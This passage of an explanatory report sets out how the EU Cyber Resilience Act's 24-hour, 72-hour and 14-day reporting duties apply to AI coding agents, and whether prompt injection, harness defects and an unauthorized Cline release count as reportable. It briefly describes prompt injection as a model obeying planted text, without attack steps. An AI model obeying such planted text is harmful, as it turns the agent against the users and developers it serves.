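Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected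 users.

The Act covers software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connects to a device or network, including versions released before the duty began. It appears to cover a coding agent that a developer installs on a laptop. The vendor's cloud service counts as part of the product if the agent can't perform its functions without it. The Act may not cover an agent that people use only through a website, or an open-source agent that nobody offers commercially.

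Most flaws that researchers report would not trigger the duty, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. The published evidence on GhostApproval and the Black Hat demonstrations doesn't meet that standard. An unauthorized release like Cline's might count as a severe incident if it happened today, since the Act's definition includes incidents that can introduce malicious code into users' systems.

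It is less certain that the Act covers prompt injection. Its definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that an attacker can exploit, which could describe a model that obeys planted text. But the Act doesn't mention prompt injection, and a vendor might argue that a known limitation of every language model is not a vulnerability in its own product. If regulators took the broad view, a vendor could have to report each new kind of injection within a day of learning that attackers were using it. A harness defect that attackers are exploiting fits the definition much more clearly.

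The Act's other requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will need a policy on coordinated disclosure. Once they release a security fix, they will also have to publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and the products affected. They may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the fix, but never disclosing a fixed vulnerability would be unlawful for products within the Act's scope.
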